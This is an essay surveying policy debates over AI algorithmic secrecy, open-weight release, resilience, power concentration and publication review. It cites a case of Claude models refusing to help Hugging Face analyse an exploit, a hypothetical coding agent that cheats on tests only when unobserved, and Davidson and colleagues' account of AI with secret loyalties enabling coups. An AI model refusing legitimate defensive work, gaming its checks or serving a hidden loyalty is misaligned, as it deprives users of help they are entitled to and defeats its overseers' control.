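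Kapoor and Narayanan also object to extraordinary intervention on grounds of liberty. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A government that used emergency powers to stop researchers from publishing or moving to another country could do all three, while a company that declines to publish a training method does none of them. Their objection therefore applies much more to compulsory secrecy than to voluntary secrecy, although companies that want state-level protection would have to accept some government involvement.

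Kapoor and Narayanan instead want resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. Their main example is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was better patching, better browsers and operating systems, and payments to people who reported flaws. Nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools later made it possible to find software flaws on a scale no person can match. The tools were freely available, and defenders used them to test their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful and that attackers had the advantage for a while. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

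Their evidence supports the claim that open tools can strengthen defence in the long run, but it is less reassuring about the next few years. One of their main theses is that organisations adopt AI slowly because they have to build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators. Attackers can skip those steps, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, but a hospital defending its network can't. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that adoption will be slow in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about slow adoption, though, their account implies that defenders will start late.

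### A framework for adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues give a more systematic account of what preparation involves. They trace harm from AI through a causal chain in which somebody develops a capability, the capability diffuses, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Guarding an algorithmic secret is a "capability-modifying" measure, meaning one that acts on development or diffusion. Adaptation covers measures that act later in the chain and would help however far the capability had spread.

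Adaptation can take the form of avoidance, defence or remedy. It could be needed, for example, if a terrorist group used AI to attack critical infrastructure such as an electricity grid.

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. States could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and could improve their ability to detect intruders in infrastructure systems before an attack.
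- Defence assumes that the group attacks anyway and tries to stop the grid from failing. Operators could use AI to find and patch weaknesses, and could share information so that an attack on one company warns the others.
- Remedy assumes that the grid does fail and tries to limit the damage. Hospitals could have backup power, engineers could practise restarting the grid, and compensation schemes could spread the cost.

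The hospital's generator works just as well whether the attackers stole a secret, discovered it themselves or used a published model. This is the main advantage of adaptation over secrecy, which fails once the secret is out. But a generator doesn't prevent the attack, and some harms are much harder to remedy than a power cut. Bernardi and colleagues present their cases as illustrations and don't claim that these particular measures would be worth the money.

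Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation alongside restrictions. They compare this to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also build flood defences. Restrictions on AI become less feasible as more organisations can train advanced models, and they block beneficial uses along with harmful ones, so Bernardi and colleagues conclude that restrictions alone are not enough.

### Three claims about secrets

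The claim that know-how spreads regardless can mean that nobody can keep secrets, that secrets last only briefly, or that secrets last but attackers lack something other than the secrets. Each version needs different evidence and has different implications for how much a company should spend on security.

Guarding secrets is wasted effort if nobody can keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to this argument when they say that the knowledge is already widespread. Many organisations do publish their methods, but that doesn't show that the methods other companies withhold also get out. The large differences in compute attributed to developer-specific know-how suggest that some companies have kept something valuable secret, at least for a time.

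Toner's argument and Kapoor and Narayanan's figure of a few months both suggest that secrets last only briefly. If so, the value of guarding them depends on what defenders can do in that time. But the figure is for the gap between models, and a secret can last longer. A rival might match a model through distillation, a different method or more spending on compute, without ever learning how the original was made. Only the gap between models matters to a terrorist group, because it wants a model to use, but a rival laboratory also wants to know how the model was made.

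Even a perfectly kept secret does little to stop attackers who lack something else they need. Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument about biological weapons. An attacker has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply tacit know-how, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words. Governments can intervene at each of those steps without controlling AI development. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) similarly suggests protecting the physical supply chain in cases where someone combines a model with sensitive biological data. Evidence about how well laboratories keep secrets has no bearing on this claim.

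The claim about other shortages is stronger for some types of attack than for others. Spreading a pathogen requires a laboratory, while breaking into a network mostly takes skill and software, both of which an AI agent might supply. Even in biology, attackers also lack skill, so a method that drew better practical guidance out of an open-weight model could matter. Claims about shortages of materials therefore weaken the case for guarding training recipes to prevent bioterrorism more than the case for guarding elicitation methods to prevent hacking.

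### Whether secrecy can buy time to adapt

The main reply to this argument is that adaptation takes time, which secrecy may provide. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi uses road safety as an example of successful adaptation. Thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But cars had been spreading for decades by then. A society with only months to prepare for a new kind of attack might badly want a few more months.

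The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that attackers are likely to benefit first. AI can quickly shorten the work of finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. It is harder to speed up the work of defenders, who have to monitor systems, check alerts, coordinate several teams and repair software that other systems depend on. The National Academies' experts conclude that limits on access to leading models, on hardware exports and on model distribution may gain time, but are unlikely to cover everything or to last. They expect long-term security to depend more on resilience.

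Restriction and adaptation are therefore complements. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the relationship as a threshold, where the same open-weight release can be too risky for a poorly prepared society and acceptable for a well-prepared one. A delay is useful if preparation improves in the meantime. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators that could track this improvement, such as the speed at which organisations install security patches and the size of medical countermeasure stocks.

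Advocates of combining resilience with delay still need to say whom they want to delay. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend both investing in resilience and extending the American lead over China to gain time. A longer lead would give hospitals more time to prepare for criminals only if criminals also got access to the models later.

Toner largely accepts the reply. She favours nonproliferation if it means the kind of "precautionary friction" that keeps new models private for a while. She has also found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which is close to her own view. Bernardi and colleagues also want to give defenders time, so they recommend staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a model.

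Kapoor and Narayanan's support is more qualified. They say that testing models before deployment could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Anthropic took this approach with Project Glasswing. In April 2026, it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and gave selected partners access so that defenders would have a head start, according to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient.

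They stop there for two reasons. The first is that temporary restrictions tend to grow. If a few months' delay isn't enough, a government will be tempted to license models and then to control what researchers may share, so they ask advocates of restrictions to say in advance how far they would go. The second is that restrictions can take the place of preparation. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government has been bad at, while giving an order to a handful of companies is comparatively easy. This second reason is a prediction about politics, and the opposite could happen, since a known deadline can make preparation more urgent.

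Commentators still disagree about open-weight releases. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage them as a source of competition and defensive tools, though they admit this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let everyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risk.

Secrecy can also shorten a buffer if companies hide what their systems can do as well as how they built them. Toner's buffer starts when people outside the laboratory learn what is coming. A developer that finds a better way to train hacking agents can withhold the method and still warn software companies and infrastructure operators about what the agents can do. If it hides the capability too, those defenders may lose months they could have spent preparing.

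## The case that secrecy concentrates power and hides risk

Secrecy can do harm even when it works. If a developer keeps a powerful method to itself for two years, nobody else can match what it does during that time, and outsiders can't test its claims about the method. Concentration of power and reduced scrutiny often occur together but need different remedies. A company that lets inspectors examine everything it does could still be far more powerful than any rival, and a minor company could hide a dangerous flaw.

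### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if developers released their source code and published their algorithms as soon as they could. He judged openness mainly by its effect on two problems that very advanced AI would raise. The control problem is how to make such systems do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that the people who control them use them for the common good.

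If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them end up near the front. Bostrom thought this would make the control problem harder because, as Aschenbrenner later argued, only a developer with a comfortable lead can pause for safety work without falling behind. A developer would also need such a lead to use a safe version of a system that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With enough competitors near the front, at least one would probably go ahead without the safeguards.

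A close race also makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, who said when OpenAI was founded that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. In *Clopen AI*, an early response to Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) considered the fear of concentrated power justified and noted that people working on AI safety disagreed about how open development should be.

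But openness doesn't always favour the many over the few. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. In it, an advanced AI requires k separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. Someone working alone for y years has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding a particular idea, and p^k of finding them all. A team of n people has a probability q = 1 − e^(−rny) of finding each idea, so it is (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

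With invented values of 0.1 for ry and ten for the team's size, q/p is about 6.6. When three ideas are missing and nobody publishes, the team is about 290 times as likely as the loner to find all three. If other people have already published two of them, the team is only about 6.6 times as likely to find the third. Secrecy therefore favours large organisations, while openness gives a small group a better chance of making the last discovery and benefiting from everyone else's work.

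The concern that secrecy concentrates power matters most if AI progress is limited by ideas. If it is limited by chips, Bostrom expected openness to shift influence towards those who already have wealth and political power, because they can buy chips. Because frontier training runs are so expensive, published methods would probably help rival companies and states much more than small groups with little money.

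Bostrom tentatively concluded that the political effects of a closer race would increase existential risk overall. Coordination is harder with many independent powers, and if some future technology favours attack over defence, one of them will eventually use it. He thought someone who cares mainly about people alive today could more plausibly prefer the closer race, since it would spread the benefits more widely.

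Bostrom's paper therefore only partly supports opponents of secrecy, and is more useful for distinguishing kinds of openness. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He sees openness about algorithms and code as the main danger, mainly in the final stages.

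He also considered a compromise in which a developer publishes early and stops when the work becomes dangerous. This would bring the early benefits of openness without the later drawbacks, but it would do little to prevent monopoly, because a promise to share is not credible if the developer can drop it at the critical moment. The leading laboratories later did something similar when they stopped publishing most of their methods.

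### Exclusive access as a route to seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes more specifically what a monopoly could lead to. Someone who wants to seize a state normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people, which would let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy.

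They describe three ways AI raises the danger. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. People inside an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others deploy, such as military robots. Or a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in cyberattack, weapons development, persuasion and strategic planning.

Algorithmic secrets matter most when they give one group exclusive access to a powerful model. Suppose a secret training method puts one company well ahead, and its leaders use the resulting model internally before anyone outside knows it exists. They could have thousands of copies look for weaknesses in military networks or plan how to win over key officials. Their opponents would have no comparable system to help detect or resist them. If the model could also do AI research, the company's lead might grow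 in the meantime.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI much more capable than today's and on a large lead. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones. That makes a decisive monopoly seem unlikely at present, although the comparison doesn't cover unreleased models that companies use internally.

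Davidson and colleagues propose sharing frontier capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access. They also want each developer to disclose what its models can do, what rules the models follow and how the company uses its compute. Governments would increase their oversight of frontier projects, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider.

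A legislature, a court and several government agencies could all use the same model over the internet while the company kept its training methods secret. But they would depend on the company to keep the service running. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that the operators of closed services can monitor users, impose restrictions or withdraw access. Shared access is a weak counterweight to concentrated power if the company can cut it off at will.

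Davidson and colleagues also favour strong information security. They want it to stop anyone, including the company's own senior executives, from secretly changing a model's loyalties or using a version without safeguards. RAND's security levels are mainly meant to stop know-how from getting out. Some measures serve both purposes, such as monitoring systems and requiring two people to approve a sensitive action. But a company could have excellent protection against spies and still leave its chief executive free to do whatever he liked with the models.

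Compartments can make abuse easier to hide. At RAND's highest level, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the secret recipe, so she is unlikely to notice if they misuse it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* presents whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy, but compartments leave fewer people who know enough to report abuse.

### Claims that outsiders cannot test

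Secrecy also deprives a developer of outside criticism. Outsiders who can't see a method can't make it safer or more powerful, but Bostrom suggests that secrecy hurts work on safety more than work on performance. It is easier to fool yourself about whether a system is safe than about whether it performs well, because poor performance shows up quickly in tests. Outsiders can correct a developer's misplaced optimism about safety. They may also be more willing than a company's own staff to work on safety, since the benefits go to everyone. Bostrom allows that an exceptionally altruistic group might do better without outside contributors, but adds that most groups probably think they fit that description.

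The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers and the public know little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated, and least of all about models that companies use only internally. According to the report, companies sometimes have to withhold information to protect trade secrets, but this makes independent study harder.

Outsiders can learn some of what secrecy hides by testing the finished model. Suppose a company says that its RL recipe doesn't reward a coding agent for cheating on tests. An outsider can give the agent programming tasks and watch for cheating. If none appears, the outsider still can't tell whether the recipe discourages cheating or has taught the agent to cheat only when nobody is likely to notice. Examining the training tasks and the checks that determine reward would help settle this, but they are among the things a company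 most wants to hide.

Lack of scrutiny can also concentrate power further. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who says that being able to examine others without being examined is one of the most important forms of power. An AI company that studies its customers' data while hiding its own methods has this power, and so does a government agency that classifies what its systems can do.

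### Open research and open-weight models as a counterweight

A prominent argument for open-weight models is that the best protection against a powerful AI owner is for many other people to have powerful AI too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that a market dominated by a few closed providers would concentrate too much power and could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. It also argues that anyone can examine an open model, while only the company's staff can examine the inner workings of a closed one.

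Brookings gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help work out what had happened. This was only one case, and the providers of closed models could have relaxed their safeguards for a trusted customer. But it shows that defenders who rely on closed models need the provider's permission, which may be slow to arrive in an emergency.

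Researchers also need access to weights for some safety work, particularly interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that outsiders can use an open-weight model to check whether a developer's claims match its behaviour. It concedes that nobody can reproduce the training without the data and code.

A company can publish its weights and still keep its algorithmic secrets, such as its RL recipe, its data-cleaning methods and its records of failed experiments. Publishing the weights spreads the model's capabilities and lets outsiders examine it, but the company keeps its advantage in building the next model. Only open research, which publishes the methods, would remove that advantage. Most of the current argument for openness concerns weights, so it supports sharing finished models more directly than sharing methods.

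Many of the people making the argument have a commercial interest in it. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, reproduced in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), arguing that open-weight models stop the gains from AI being "concentrated in a few hands". The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* supports open models but notes that Nvidia would profit from having many small builders who need chips, and that Meta's open models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. It raises equal suspicion about Anthropic, which did not sign, because the restrictions its chief executive prefers would favour companies that already have compute.

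The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' use of AI models through paid online interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. This concentration is milder than the monopoly Davidson and colleagues fear, since customers can switch between the three providers or use a somewhat less capable open model.

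Advocates of openness generally admit that it makes misuse harder to prevent. The companies' letter says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and Brookings considers it fair to criticize them for lacking guardrails. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that flaws can spread quickly and malicious users can easily bypass safeguards, though it considers the added risk over closed models still unclear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that releasing some models' weights might enable severe misuse, even with safeguards, and that keeping some models closed might concentrate a great deal of power. Both risks could well apply to the same model.

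Truthout makes the more radical criticism that this kind of openness does not change who owns the strongest systems. Organisations still need hardware and expertise to run an open-weight model, and its developer decides whether to release another. A company that publishes last year's model while using a much better one internally helps its critics somewhat but keeps nearly all of its power.

### One tenfold saving, four ways to handle it

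An example with invented figures shows how reducing the concentration of power can increase proliferation, and vice versa. A leading developer can spend $1 billion on a training run, its two rivals can spend $500 million each, and a mid-sized company can spend $60 million. A certain dangerous capability costs $500 million to reach, so all but the mid-sized company can afford it. The leader then discovers a method that cuts the compute needed for any given result by a factor of ten, and must decide what to do with it.

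| Decision | Leader's advantage over each rival | Who gains | Who can check or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Rises from 2x to 20x | The leader, and its customers if it cuts prices | Directors and the few employees who know |
| Share it with the government | Stays at 20x unless officials pass the method on | The leader, and any agency with chips of its own | Officials, and legislators or courts if the law gives them access |
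| License it to both rivals | Returns to 2x | All three developers, with the leader also earning fees | The rivals' researchers, within the terms of the licence |
| Publish it | Returns to 2x | Everyone who trains models, including the mid-sized company | Anyone, but nobody can withdraw it |

If the leader keeps the method secret, its $1 billion buys what would cost a rival $10 billion. On Aschenbrenner's estimate of annual progress, a tenfold saving equals about two years of progress. The leader could use that time to test its systems carefully, as Bostrom hoped, or to make itself impossible to challenge. Rivals can't object because they don't know the method exists. Secrecy still slows proliferation, though, because the mid-sized company still can't reach the dangerous capability.

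The leader could tell the government only that the saving exists and what it makes possible, which would let officials prepare without giving them a new capability. If it also handed over the method, an agency with enough chips could train powerful models. That might provide a check on the company, but it could also give a few officials the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

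Licensing returns the leader's advantage to its earlier level but still excludes the mid-sized company. Both rivals can test the method and find faults in it, though a confidentiality clause might stop them from telling the public. The leader loses most of the spare time it could have spent on safety, unless the licence obliges all three companies to take the same precautions. Spies also have three companies to target instead of one. The leader has little reason to sell such an advantage unless forced to, and three companies that share a secret have a common interest in excluding a fourth.

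Publication gives everyone the same multiplier, so it doesn't change the ratio between the leader and its rivals. But it brings the dangerous capability within the mid-sized company's reach, because $60 million now buys what used to cost $600 million. If that company then released its model's weights, small groups would have the capability too.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the last of these steps, the release of a dangerous AI model. Its central idea is that release adds little for people who would soon have found an equivalent anyway. If actors find substitutes at a rate λ per year, an immediate release adds a fraction e^(−λt) of the full capability at time t. In the baseline, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so one year after release the model adds about 39% of the full capability for the adversaries and about 50% for the defenders.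 On these assumptions, withholding the model hurts defenders more than it hurts sophisticated adversaries.

However, opportunistic attackers with no other source gain nearly 100%. Commey finds that their misuse, and the inability to recall a released model, may outweigh the benefit to defenders. The rates are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the range of values allowed. The analysis is most useful as a warning against treating everyone outside the company as a single group, since the same release can help a hospital, do little for a foreign intelligence service and make a criminal gang far more capable.

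### Limiting power while the methods stay closed

People who want to guard know-how can reply that solving these problems doesn't require publishing it. A government could restrict what a company does with its advantage, and inspectors could examine the company's systems, without rivals or terrorists learning how to build them. Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness supports this, because outsiders can learn about a project's capabilities, plans and goals without seeing its code.

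Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) combine secrecy with oversight in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They are concerned with AI agents that could rapidly improve themselves or other systems to the point of catastrophe, with little human help and limited compute. Before agents can do this, Clymer and colleagues want developers to secure their critical software against well-resourced attackers and their own AI systems. They also want developers to tell their home governments promptly about any emerging catastrophic risks, including from models used only internally. They accept that proliferation can spread benefits and reduce the concentration of power, but they favour caution at that level of capability until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

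That reply works only if the government finds out in time. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those used inside companies. Disclosure laws and outside evaluators are meant to close such gaps, but can do so only if they cover what a company does before it releases a model.

It also assumes that overseers can understand what they are told without knowing the method. Testing a model's capabilities doesn't usually require knowing the method, but predicting the next model's capabilities may. If a secret method cut the compute needed for training tenfold, an official who knew only how much compute the company used would badly underestimate the training run. The company would have to disclose at least the size of the saving. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues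 that companies can give governments sensitive commercial information at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. If the government can't, the secret could leak from there too.

Knowing about a danger helps little unless someone has the power to stop it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly. Those powers would have to work against a company that employs most of the experts and perhaps supplies the AI that the government itself relies on.

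The assumption hardest to defend is that the government won't abuse the advantage. Bostrom pointed out that openness about capabilities makes it easier for a government to see when to take over a leading project. Some people would welcome a takeover, but it would leave the methods secret and give them to officials who also control the police and the army. If the head of government is the one trying to seize power, confidential reports from the company only help the attempt. Davidson and colleagues' proposal to share access among independent parties addresses this danger, provided at least some of those parties don't answer to the head of government and can tell the public what they find.

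## The cases for selective publication and for limits on research

People who want to guard know-how and people who expect it to spread both tend to treat it all alike. Some researchers would instead judge each finding separately, publish those that help defenders more than attackers, and hold back the rest. Others want governments to stop some of the research altogether, because they think secrecy is inadequate however well a company chooses its secrets. A method that stays inside one company still makes that company's models more powerful, and it makes such models easier to build for everyone who learns it later.

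### How true information can do harm

Much of the vocabulary for judging findings one at a time comes from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. It then classifies these hazards by the form the information takes.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable physicist might need only the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb to work out the rest alone. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, because others learn from it that the search will succeed. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so pointing out an especially potent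 one saves an adversary from having to search for it.

The type of hazard affects what a company achieves by keeping an algorithmic secret. A reinforcement learning recipe that fills thousands of lines of code is mostly a data hazard, and a paper that describes the results without the code reveals fairly little. The idea of a reasoning model was an idea hazard, and the product revealed it. A safety report warning that a particular open-weight model gives good advice on a specific toxin is an attention hazard, even if it omits the prompts.

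Bostrom points out that trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it, since an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. He doesn't recommend secrecy as a general policy, and thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. AI companies have such an interest, since they profit from keeping methods secret whether or not the methods are dangerous.

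### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the largest versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics, drawing on arguments from computer security, replied that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

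In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether those arguments carry over to AI. In their framework, how much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another, and whether they could understand and apply it. Publication is most useful to people who can use a finding but could not make it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

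Each part of a release most helps people who can use it but couldn't easily have produced it themselves. A scientific insight helps highly capable laboratories that had narrowly missed it. Code helps people who lack the skill to rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help those who can't afford the training run. By withholding the code and weights, a developer can therefore publish an insight without giving small groups much direct help. The paper may still help such groups later if other people build easy-to-use tools from it.

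The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software flaws do well on all of these. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing a flaw is therefore reasonable once the software's maker has had time to respond.

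In some other fields, defenders gain less from publication. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems building by building. Nuclear engineering is a worse case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

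Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often resemble the locks more than the software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. In their example, criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. A detector might help, but it could require surveillance of calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a finding could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

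Concern has since shifted from fake text towards cyberattack, which fits the comparison with software better, but still only in part. The maker of a program can patch a flaw that an AI agent finds, but if a developer publishes the recipe that trained the agent, defenders have to deal with every flaw that all such agents go on to find. An elicitation method for an open-weight model is harder still to counter, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

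Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers set aside a common argument for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same result, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, their shared expectation comes true. The recommendation makes sense for a field that can agree on common rules. It is less persuasive for a company whose foreign competitors publish whatever they like, since that company would bear the disadvantages of restraint and delay attackers by perhaps a few weeks.

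### Who would decide

In 2023 Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, proposed that each AI company set up a catastrophic risk review board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would first skim a proposed paper and exempt it if it was plainly harmless. Otherwise they would read it in full and advise the company's leaders to publish it, withhold it or remove certain details. Wasil and colleagues let each company decide whether the board's rulings would be binding, and encourage researchers to consult the board before starting a project, when changing course is easy.

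Wasil and colleagues didn't expect the board to have a heavy workload. OpenAI listed only 18 publications for 2022, and they thought a board would need to review about three to ten decisions in full. They were more worried about pressure on its members, who might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper that the company's leaders were keen to publish. A board made up of employees can't do much about that, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation might eventually run it.

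Their main model is an American panel that advises on biological research with possible military or terrorist uses. In 2011 it reviewed a paper on how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals, and recommended removing critical details of the method. Leading researchers then agreed to a voluntary pause of about a year while governments and scientists worked on safety standards. The panel gained time for better rules, but it had no power to keep the method secret, and *Science* eventually published the original article.

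Scientists also want credit for their discoveries, which gives them a reason to publish early. Wasil and colleagues propose "responsive release" as a remedy. Researchers would write up a sensitive finding, timestamp it digitally and store it in an encrypted private archive. They would publish it when another team announced much the same result, or after a set period if they chose to. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as an anagram, which let him prove he had found it first without revealing it. Wasil and colleagues think the archive would be most useful for new model architectures and scaling laws. But somebody would have to decide whether a rival's paper was similar enough, and the original team might still have to share the credit.

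All of this assumed that companies wanted to publish. Since the leading companies now withhold most of their methods, a board that reviewed only papers would have little to review. The board could be more useful if it also decided which secrets deserve expensive protection and what to tell defenders about them.

### A general efficiency gain and a narrow technique

The item-by-item approach works well for some kinds of know-how and badly for others. The table compares an ordinary software flaw with two kinds of algorithmic secret: a general gain in training efficiency and a method for drawing one dangerous skill out of an open-weight model.

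| Question | Software flaw | General efficiency gain | Narrow elicitation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains most from learning it? | Attackers who had not found it | Any developer able to train models | Small groups that have the model but lack the skill |
| Does it point to a defence? | Yes, a patch | No particular one | Sometimes, such as closer screening of DNA orders |
| Can its holder tell only the defenders? | Yes, starting with the software's maker | Hardly, because defenders and rivals use the same methods | Yes, because few people need it |
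| Does withholding it cost much? | Little, if only for a few weeks | A great deal | Little |

Suppose a developer finds a way to train any language model with a third of the usual compute. A hospital supplier could use it to build a better diagnostic model, and a company careless about misuse could use it to build a better hacking agent. The review board can't remove the dangerous part of the paper, because the harmful and harmless uses depend on the same few equations. The board could only guess whether cheaper models in general do more harm than good. RAND calls that question highly contested, and the board's three members, from the safety, governance and security teams, are unlikely to settle it in two weeks.

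Reviewing papers one at a time can also miss the combined effect of small gains. Suppose that five papers each describe a method that cuts training compute by a quarter, and that the savings combine fully. A board would probably pass all five because none looks alarming alone, yet together they cut compute to about 24% of the original (0.75 to the fifth power), roughly a fourfold reduction. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated something like this and advised researchers to assess a whole strand of work, including what it might lead to. One objection to restricting GPT-2 had been that its text was hard to steer, but later research soon began to solve that problem. The advice is harder to apply to training efficiency, where the relevant strand is most of machine learning.

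A narrow technique is much easier to judge. A researcher might, for example, find a short fine-tuning procedure that makes a published model give expert help with one class of toxin. Few people would have a legitimate use for the procedure, and the researcher could name most of them: the model's developer, government testers and perhaps a few biologists. The researcher could give them the details privately and tell the public only that the model is riskier than it seemed. According to Wasil and colleagues, scientists who discovered a new and highly lethal nerve toxin took this approach, leaving its genetic sequence out of their first publication but sharing it with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin.

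The public warning would still be an attention hazard, and a skilled attacker might reconstruct the procedure. But the board would be weighing a recognisable danger against a small loss. Item-by-item review therefore suits elicitation methods and training tasks aimed at particular weapons. For general training methods, the board could do little more than choose between publishing nearly everything and nearly nothing.

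### Stopping the research

In 2011, Bostrom also raised the possibility of investing less in making certain discoveries. He imagined a country that has far better weapons than its enemies but can't keep secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation ahead. If it invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same, but both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. Such a country would be safer if it developed weapons more slowly.

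The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies similar reasoning to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The team believes that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and that the system could cause human extinction regardless of who builds it. On this view, even perfect secrecy offers no protection, because the company that holds the secret is also a danger.

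Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a little below the scale of some near-frontier models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

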